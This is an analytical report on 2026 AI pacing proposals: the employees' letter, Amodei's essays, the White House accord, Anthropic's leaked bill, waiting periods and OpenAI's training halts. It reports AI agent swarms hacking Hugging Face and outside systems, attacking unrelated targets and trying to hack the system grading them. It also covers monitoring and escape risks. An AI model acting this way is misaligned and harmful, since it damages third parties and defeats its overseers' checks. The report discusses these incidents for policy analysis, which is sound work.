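As Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the employees asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. This was a much smaller and more practical request than that of the 2023 pause letter, which demanded a verifiable pause when nobody had a way to verify one. But the employees did not say which tools they meant, how long these would take to build, or what evidence should lead a government to use them.

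It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, and its website later listed 1,171. Anthropic is the best represented among the 20 names that head the list:

| Employer | Names in the first 20 | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI and its Foundation | 4 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
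| Google | 4 | Anca Dragan, vice president for AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | 3 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist |
| Thinking Machines | 1 | John Schulman, chief scientist |

Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Their endorsements matter more than the number of signatories, because staff who sign as individuals do not commit their employer. The signatories' seniority is still informative, because the people who directed research at OpenAI and Meta were asking for a way to restrain their own work.

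xAI did not endorse the letter, and none of the first 20 signatories worked there. Some of the others may have. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that Musk had "pointedly" stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. This is fair for 2026, but it overlooks his signature on the 2023 letter, which asked for more than the employees did.

Several signatories added personal comments that went further than the shared text. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which no one is willing to stop alone. Schulman, who helped found OpenAI and now works at a smaller rival, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He also valued the letter because it made it common knowledge that many insiders saw the need. Each company races because it expects the others to, so if they all know that the rest would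 prefer to hold back, they have more reason to negotiate, although none has yet given anything up.

Mowshowitz observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that much of the disagreement about the letter stemmed from different forecasts. People who expected AI to advance slowly anyway saw little use for a mechanism for slowing it, while those who expected machines to take over AI research within a year or two thought the government should already have built one.

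### Amodei's case for slowing down

An Anthropic researcher resigned publicly on 9 September, fearing that the company was acting irresponsibly with a technology that might threaten human existence. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were increasingly able to help build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which, by his account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked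 computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a guess about models that did not exist yet, and he offered no calculation for it. His argument that every company should act as if the accident had happened to it was better supported, since Anthropic had four cases of its own.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align each model (make it pursue what its developers intend) and safeguard it, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. He did not mean that companies should halt training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

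He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown earlier. In 2023, he wrote, the idea "made little sense", because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Altman had raised a similar objection at the time.

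This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was also meant to allow time for audits, regulators and safety standards, none of which required more capable models to study. The United States still had no compulsory federal tests in September 2026. Amodei himself told the Senate in July 2023 that a substantial slowdown might be "a necessary outcome" of strict standards. An early delay might therefore have been useful, although it is far from certain that anyone would have used it well.

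### The three steps

Amodei's plan begins with embedding evaluators, such as staff from METR, at every frontier company. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of its training processes and finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

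This step is valuable because outsiders cannot otherwise see how fast a company is developing AI. A system card describes a model after training, while an evaluator inside the company can notice a skipped test or an undeclared training run as it happens. But the evaluator can only observe and report, so whether this slows development depends on who reads the reports and what they can do about them.

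In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without the government's help. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to hold back their output, and a court could see an agreement to improve products more slowly in much the same way. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) also found it unclear whether the authorities would allow such an agreement. A law or a formal exemption would solve the problem, but Congress or the administration would have to act first.

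The third step is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, while keeping export controls on advanced chips. Amodei included it because the second step, pacing among democracies, "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian states. If democracies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would overtake them.

Under this limit, if Chinese developers carry on as before, American companies can gain only as much time as their lead, however much they slow down. Suppose they are nine months ahead and cut their speed by half. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 18 months. In that time they make nine months' worth of progress, so they gain nine months for safety work. If they slow to a quarter of normal speed, the lead lasts 12 months and they make three months' worth of progress, which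 again gains them nine months. Amodei's "extra year or two" therefore requires either a lead of a year or two or slower progress in China.

Export controls could provide the latter. Let the lead be *L* months, let American companies move at a fraction *r* of normal speed, and let Chinese developers move at a fraction *c*, which is higher than *r*. The time gained before the lead runs out is then

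*L* × (1 − *r*) ÷ (*c* − *r*).

With *L* = 9, *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, this gives the nine months already calculated. If a shortage of chips cuts Chinese developers to three-quarters of normal speed, so that *c* = 0.75, the gain doubles to 18 months. It is therefore consistent to want both to slow American AI and to keep chips from China. The calculation omits at least one effect that would help Amodei's case. Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down if those models came out less often.

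Export controls may also make the third step harder, since China has little reason to sign an agreement that leaves it permanently behind. But a government could equally offer to lift some controls in return for inspections. That would give China a reason to agree, but it would leave the government without the protection of those controls if the inspections failed. The exchange would be safe only if verification worked very well, and Amodei recognised that verifying compliance would be hard.

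### What Musk and Altman endorsed

About an hour after the essay appeared, Musk replied on X, "Dario is right." At 12:30 that afternoon Altman posted, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." In the evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but thought the details needed working through.

Altman's endorsement had more substance, because he also pledged to adopt "independent evaluators with employee-like access", the first step of the plan. But in his post he did not specify a rate of progress that OpenAI would accept, give a date, or address how the companies should reach an agreement or what to do about China. Because he had specified no rate, he was free to say later that OpenAI was already moving at the right pace.

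Musk's three-word post did not commit xAI to anything. He did not mention evaluators or explain how the post fitted with his position in July, when he wanted rivals to check each other and the government to stay in the background. Amodei wanted professional outsiders to do the checking and governments to require it. Musk may have changed his mind in seven weeks, or he may have agreed only that AI was moving too fast, which he had been saying for years. The post was still a departure for him, since he had kept out of the July letter, and it meant that all three companies publicly supported a slower pace on the same day.

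The three companies' interests in a slowdown differed, and depended on whether it would limit each company's rate of improvement or cap the ability of every model, which Amodei left open. Suppose the companies' models score 100, 90 and 60 on a scale of ability. If a rule lets each company improve by 10% a year, they reach 110, 99 and 66 after a year and stay in the same order. If the rule instead forbids any model from scoring above 110, the third company can catch up with the first. The leader would prefer the first rule, and a company further behind would prefer the second. All three chief executives could therefore call for pacing and later disagree about what it means.

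### Capture, concentrated power and a full pause

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, spent that Saturday arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Late that evening, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

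Anthropic had already admitted evaluators without waiting, and Altman had promised to do the same. This answers only part of the challenge, because a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by training more slowly. The larger problem is that Sacks's test doesn't distinguish a sincere company from a cynical one. A company that wanted a slowdown for everybody's safety would still be reluctant to slow down alone, and a company that wanted to burden its rivals would also refuse. His two arguments are also hard to reconcile, because if slowing down hands the lead to China, he should not want the two companies to do it voluntarily either.

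The charge of regulatory capture has some merit against the second step, a limit on the rate of progress. Such a limit could protect the companies already in front far more than evaluators would, particularly if those companies helped to write it. Evaluators would cost a frontier company little compared with its spending on training, and a small start-up would not need them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a related complaint from the opposite political direction. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and he wanted regulation. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he objected to an industry policing itself. He concluded that people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. Amodei had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory and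 to support the other two steps, so Karpf's objection applies less to the plan as written than to the voluntary parts that would remain if governments did nothing.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected that a slowdown would concentrate power. A few companies that agreed on how fast anyone may advance would have a great deal of power, and a government that enforced the agreement would have more. But racing can also concentrate power. The first company to achieve recursive self-improvement might pull too far ahead for anyone to catch, in which case a slower pace would keep more companies competing. Which danger is greater depends on how likely such a breakaway is and on who sets the limit. Zuckerberg's chief scientist, Zhao, had signed the July letter and warned there that society might not be ready for the current rate of progress.

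Others thought Amodei was asking for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported the launch of Team Human, a campaign demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

Part of Amodei's essay supports the case for a full pause. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. If so, researchers have years of work to do on existing models and do not need stronger ones to begin. A pause also has a practical advantage over pacing, because inspectors can more easily tell whether a company is training a large new model than whether it is improving its models 20% too fast. The argument over the June blueprints had already shown that there was no agreed way to measure the rate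 of progress.

Amodei's answer is based on the benefits that a delay would postpone. He wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On that view, each year of a complete stop means many deaths that AI might have prevented. His estimate is very optimistic, but the argument works with a much lower one. His argument about China also applies more strongly to a pause than to pacing, because a complete stop would use up the American lead faster. Neither argument rules out a pause that China joined, since the lead would then survive and the decision would depend on whether the danger outweighed the lost benefits.

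### The White House accord

The companies made their next joint commitment on 29 September, when President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The commitment did not concern the pace of development. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others depend on.

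The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino sets out:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds
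- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. Musk had suggested similar regular calls in July, but the accord does not include his idea of giving rivals early access to models.

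The accord has no legal force and contains no penalty for a company that ignores its measures. The text says only that turning them into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that he also thought it was "almost like a constitution".

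California's SB 53 might make the accord indirectly enforceable. If a company wrote the accord's four layers into its safety framework, the state could fine it for ignoring them. The accord does not require this, so a company could easily show that it takes its signature seriously by doing it voluntarily.

Signing was a change for xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments of 2023 or 2024 and had published the least of the three companies about its safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic conceded less, because both had already asked Congress to require outside assessment. The accord's auditor is also weaker than the embedded evaluator that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised 17 days earlier to admit, because nothing in the third layer gives the auditor access like an employee's.

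The second and fourth layers may be the most useful. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A team that reported to independent directors would have been harder to ignore. But it would have helped only if the directors were willing to overrule the executives, and the accord lets each company choose those directors.

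Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the job as done. Both descriptions fit the text, because the accord calls for companies to supervise their work more carefully but does not limit how fast they do it.

It set no deadlines either. The companies set some in December, when they agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They put off the standards for the controls, and the reviews by their boards, until January, so the auditors were due to be hired before the companies had settled the standards for the audits.

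## October to December 2026: draft bills, waiting periods and limits on training

Seventeen days after the White House accord, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Safety advocates attacked it as too weak. By the end of November, Amodei had outlined a much stricter law and OpenAI had proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people.

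### Anthropic's leaked draft

The draft would have let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, pointed out that the thresholds mirror those in California's SB 53. But SB 53 uses them to define which dangers a company must write about, while Anthropic used them to define when the government may act. Thresholds that are too high in a disclosure law deprive the public of some information, but in a blocking law they can keep the government from preventing a disaster.

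Independent evaluators would have periodically assessed each company and its frontier models. They would have registered with the Commerce Department but could have certified themselves. Each company could have paid its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have had a reason to be lenient, a problem Anthropic had recognised in June.

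Under the draft, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then have asked a federal court in Washington to suspend the model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the draft barred every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

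According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the department would have had to make its own detailed case in court, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have had to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

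The draft would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including those in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would have kept their laws on child safety and civil rights, but their legislatures and courts could not have suspended a model because of catastrophic risk.

### The dispute over the draft

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Under that bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model and justify the order at a hearing afterwards, and the government would license the organisations that judge the largest developers' safeguards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

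Nathan Calvin of Encode, the lawyer whom OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it told the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from allowing it. His objection is slightly overstated, because the department would have had to prove an imminent danger to get an order, so the judge would have heard extensive evidence of that harm. But the instruction would have given a developer a second chance to win after the department had proved the danger.

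Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it even harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model. That seems right for state courts, where the draft would have removed one way to get such an order without adding an easier one.

Hashim praised the draft's provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. His most serious complaint was that it was too rigid. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what counts as a safe model, and the states would have lost much of their power to do so, leaving those decisions to Congress. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. In 2024 Anthropic had warned California against writing the wrong precautions into law, and the usual remedy for that problem is to let an agency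 revise the rules.

Anthropic at first defended the draft. A spokesperson told *Politico* that it represented the framework the company had published in June and called its contents "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then described the text as a translation of the June framework for a few offices that had asked what it would look like as a bill. He said it left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to turn into legislative language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length.

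Cimino conceded most on state law. He said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised a revision to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people. He accepted that the bar for blocking must not be so high that nobody uses the power, but he still wanted courts to apply "a meaningful standard" to guard against abuse.

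The draft carried over only part of the June framework. In June, Anthropic had listed four grounds for blocking a model, three of which concerned missing reports or inadequate evaluators. The draft kept only the fourth, that the model was dangerous, and required the danger to be imminent. The June framework had also made preemption of state law conditional on a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own main proposals. Cimino explained that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left the states unconstrained. This is probably true, but Mowshowitz objected that a company that opens with a compromise invites Congress to settle for less.

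Anthropic had a reason to fear blocking powers, since the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to force it to withdraw Claude Fable 5. But Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls. If so, the draft's safeguards would have covered only the new blocking power, and officials could have improvised with export controls again, so the draft would not have protected Anthropic very well.

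Cimino compared the court procedure to how the government handles urgent risks from chemicals and unsafe workplaces. Mowshowitz answered that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo and that the government should take a model down first and argue later. He also noted that under the workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. A similar rule for AI could address much of the objection to delay while keeping a judge involved from the start.

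### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, on 30 November, Amodei published his outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, summarises much of the detail. The five principles are:

1. Companies assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
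2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government can block a release or a training run.
3. Embedded evaluators check inside each company that its safety practices work as described.
4. A company waits, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger new model helps to build the next one.
5. A qualified agency blocks models that reach set levels of ability without safeguards to match.

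Amodei had considered applying the fifth principle differently, by limiting the computing power that companies use for research into stronger models. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer. A company that solves a safety problem early can move ahead, whereas a fixed limit on computing power would slow that company and a careless rival equally.

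On state law, Amodei wrote that "any federal bill should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He also wanted companies that obey the new rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz had rejected Anthropic's draft in October, but he agreed with both of these positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

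The outline differs from the draft on almost every disputed point. Under the outline, testers would need a licence, the government could act through an administrative process without first persuading a judge, and states could go further in most areas. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even without imminent danger. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, when Amodei wanted compulsory tests but no licences.

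*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei on why he no longer relied on voluntary action: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He called his text an early outline. Lawmakers would still have to choose the agency, set the thresholds and decide how much stronger a model must be before the waiting period applies, and companies could weaken the law considerably at each step.

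Others wanted Amodei to go further. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to overtake the best human researchers soon. Its reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), called the essay a step in the right direction. But Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with Beijing. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the American lead.

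Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard it is to make a very capable model safe. If it takes a year or two of extra work, the United States might be able to find that time without China's cooperation, but a national law cannot provide a decade. Neither man can show how long the work will take, but Lifland's plan has the advantage of testing China's willingness to negotiate before using up the US lead.

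A bill on these lines would have better prospects in 2027. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that their leaders had joined the calls for legislation. Trump has dismissed such calls, and a bill would still need his signature unless two-thirds of each house voted to override him. Separately, Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune (the Republican leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating with each other in October. Others, including Maria Cantwell, wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models than the three were discussing.

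### One suspected danger under both texts

Suppose a company begins training a model in January. In February, early tests suggest that it might help a trained biologist through a difficult step in making a pathogen. The results are unclear, and nobody knows of a group trying to exploit the model. The company starts using it internally in April and plans to release it in June.

| Stage | Leaked draft | November principles |
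|---|---|---|
| February, during training | Only the company can stop it | An agency can stop the training run |
| April, internal use begins | Only the company can stop it | The company assesses the risk again, an agency can intervene, and the model may not yet help build its successor |
| June, planned release | Only the company can stop it | An agency can block the release until the safeguards are good enough |
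| July, the danger becomes imminent | A judge can, if the Commerce Department proves its case | An agency can |

Under the draft, the evaluator might describe its suspicion in a March report, but it would not have to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours, because the danger is not imminent. If the department went to court anyway, it would lose. No other agency or state could suspend the model. The department might still try export controls, as it did in June 2026.

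By July someone has to discover the threat, the evaluator has to finish an assessment, and the department has to write a petition and win in court. The model remains available until these steps are complete. If the company has published the model's weights, a court order cannot recover copies that others have already downloaded.

Until July, the FRONTIER Act would lead to nearly the same result as the draft, because its emergency power also requires an imminent risk. The critics were right that the Act would allow quicker action in an emergency and better evaluators beforehand. But neither bill deals with a danger that the government suspects months in advance, when officials could stop a model with the least disruption.

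The November principles also have a drawback. If further tests in August showed that the model was harmless, the agency would have held back a useful product for two months, or longer if it had stopped the training in February. An official who wanted to punish a company could also invent a suspicion more easily than an imminent catastrophe. Amodei asked for a defined process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, so the principles depend heavily on published criteria and quick appeals.

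### How much a waiting period would slow AI

Amodei described the fourth principle, the waiting period, as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Anthropic has begun a 14-day version on its own. If a company normally takes 120 days to get from one frontier model to the next, and all work on the next model stops during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, to 134 days. A 60-day wait would lengthen it by 50%, to 180 days, and a 90-day wait by 75%, to 210 days.

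In practice, work would continue. Researchers could use the previous model, which has already finished its own wait, while colleagues test the new one. Let the new model make research *g* times as fast as the old one. In a wait of *w* days, the old model does as much as the new one would do in *w* ÷ *g* days, so the company loses only

*w* × (1 − 1 ÷ *g*) days.

If the new model makes research 25% faster, *g* is 1.25 and the company loses a fifth of the wait:

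| Wait | Longer if all work stops | Longer if the new model is 25% faster | Longer if it is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 2% | 6% |
| 60 days | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 90 days | 75% | 15% | 38% |

The last column is the best argument for the idea. A waiting period slows AI only a little when each model is slightly better than the last, and much more when models are improving in large jumps. It also gives testers time to find out whether a model is trustworthy before it works on its successor, which could be valuable even if the next model were delayed by only a few days.

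Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, made a more elaborate calculation using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is small because research continues during the wait with an AI model that is only slightly behind. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI will advance, so the exact number of days is unreliable. Still, 126 days is much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped in September pacing would gain.

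The wait would gain that much only if there were many more generations of models and work stopped each time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for his own argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits would add up to at most 84 days if each lasted 14 days, 360 days if each lasted 60, and about a year and a half if each lasted 90.

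The effect of a waiting period also depends on what the company is barred from doing during it. In a forum post from 11 November, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposed banning all internal use of a new model except safety testing. The wait would start when the company gave an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The auditor could then check the date and confirm that the company had not swapped in a different model.

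This is stricter than a ban on using the model for research into stronger models, and probably easier to enforce. Under the narrower rule, an engineer could ask the new model to fix ordinary software that the research team also uses, and an inspector would have to decide whether that counted as research. The wider ban would avoid this question but delay uses unrelated to building the next model.

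The proposal would let a company continue training the same model during the wait. If the law stopped training too, companies would submit fewer early versions for testing, since each submission would slow them down. They could also keep improving their methods during the wait and then make a larger jump when it ended. These are good reasons to let training continue, but doing so reduces the time the wait can gain.

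### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and gave this as a reason both to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and to keep building smarter AI, which they thought "imperative".

*People must remain in control of the future* proposed two principles. The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted by Downes (2026) in a commentary with the same title. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before moving past each threshold of ability. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became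 more capable. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure progress the week before, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. It uses perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *n* tokens, let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The perplexity is

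(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. The model is then about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and published its own scores.

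A common score would help companies agree on a limit, because they could calculate it without a panel of experts. But they would have to use the same text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. They would also have to keep the text secret, because a model that had seen it in training would look more capable than it was. The score also doesn't measure much of what makes a model dangerous. Training a model further to carry out long tasks and giving it access to a computer may greatly increase the harm it can do without making it any better at predicting text.

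OpenAI did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a numerical limit or an inspector, OpenAI could keep building stronger models without contradicting anything it wrote. Downes called the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a company that accepts the second principle accepts that it must prove something before it proceeds.

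The statement is also less specific about government than OpenAI's June blueprint, which asked Congress to require tests before release. Parekh found no government role, waiting period or enforcement in the statement. It may add to the blueprint rather than replace it, in which case OpenAI would want both federal tests and an industry limit. But the blueprint gives no agency the power to stop a release or a training run, and Amodei now wants the government to be able to stop both.

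On the same day, Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), an objection that applies to both companies' plans. He argued that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement, under strong pressure to let development continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. He also compared waiting for a model to approach a danger threshold with driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge.

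Amodei's proposal partly addresses the second objection, because an agency could act during training and the waiting period would slow companies even below the thresholds. The first objection is harder to address, and it suggests that a fixed waiting period has one advantage over a test of safeguards, because an inspector can count days without deciding whether a model is safe.

Musk and xAI apparently took no public position on Anthropic's draft, Amodei's principles or OpenAI's statement. VandeHei and Allen collected industry leaders' statements from around 30 November, quoting Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but mentioned Musk only for his support in September. That support may not extend to the new proposals, because in July he had wanted rivals to do most of the checking, while Amodei was now asking for an agency that could stop a training run at xAI.

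### Measuring ability or computation

Amodei prefers thresholds based on a model's abilities, which would be a change from the laws already in force. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same figure. A company with good enough algorithms could train a frontier model with fewer operations and have no obligations to the public under the two state laws.

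Lawmakers could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, as Europe has done and as Anthropic proposed in June, but this would help only for a while. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will need only 10²⁵ in about 3.3 years, or in 2.1 years if efficiency triples annually.

Amodei's preference also suits Anthropic, which has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power and would suffer from a limit on using it. Parekh points out that such a limit would directly reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds would not. But computing power is one of the main drivers of AI progress, so limiting it could slow the whole field, even if the amount used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous that model is.

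A law could combine the two measures. A low compute threshold would determine, before training, which models need tests, and the test results would determine what the developer may do next. Regular tests during training would then reveal a dangerous ability before training was finished.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, saw Amodei's plan as regulatory capture. He wrote that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. A compute threshold exempts most of those models automatically. Under a rule based only on ability, their makers might have to pay for tests to learn that the rule does not apply to them. Lawmakers could exempt models clearly too weak to be dangerous, but they could not safely exempt every small model, because one that anyone can download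 and modify may have few safeguards left.

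## What the companies did in 2026 while calling for a slower pace

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training in 2026 and gave outside evaluators access. Most of the stops followed accidents, and those that have ended lasted several weeks at most. Both companies kept releasing stronger models. xAI is not known to have taken similar steps to stop training or admit evaluators, although Musk also endorsed a slower pace.

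### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face. It then stopped some of its training for two weeks, which it announced on 18 August. *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company did not answer when asked when the slowdown had begun. OpenAI later said it began in late July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

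The halt covered only part of OpenAI's work. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for the models it was about to deploy. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI also disabled a research prototype that had taken part in the attack and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but smaller runs continued.

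The accident was only one reason for OpenAI's August halt. Tests had also suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release, might have "critical" cyber abilities. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a critical model until it knows which safeguards would be enough. If the tests were right, OpenAI had already promised to do part of what it did in August. That makes the halt less of a sacrifice, but the halt is still good evidence that the framework influenced OpenAI even when it was expensive to follow. By December OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, so it had presumably decided that the danger was smaller than it had feared or that its safeguards were good enough.

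OpenAI also added new monitoring tools, which are meant to alert the safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI замедлила обучение своих сильнейших моделей на две недели*, a report on a Russian technology site, says the monitoring requires 20% more computing. If that applied to all training, and if chips were the bottleneck, OpenAI would get 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%, as much training from the same chips. Over a year it would lose about two months' worth of training, more than it lost in the two-week halt, though the monitoring attracted much less attention.

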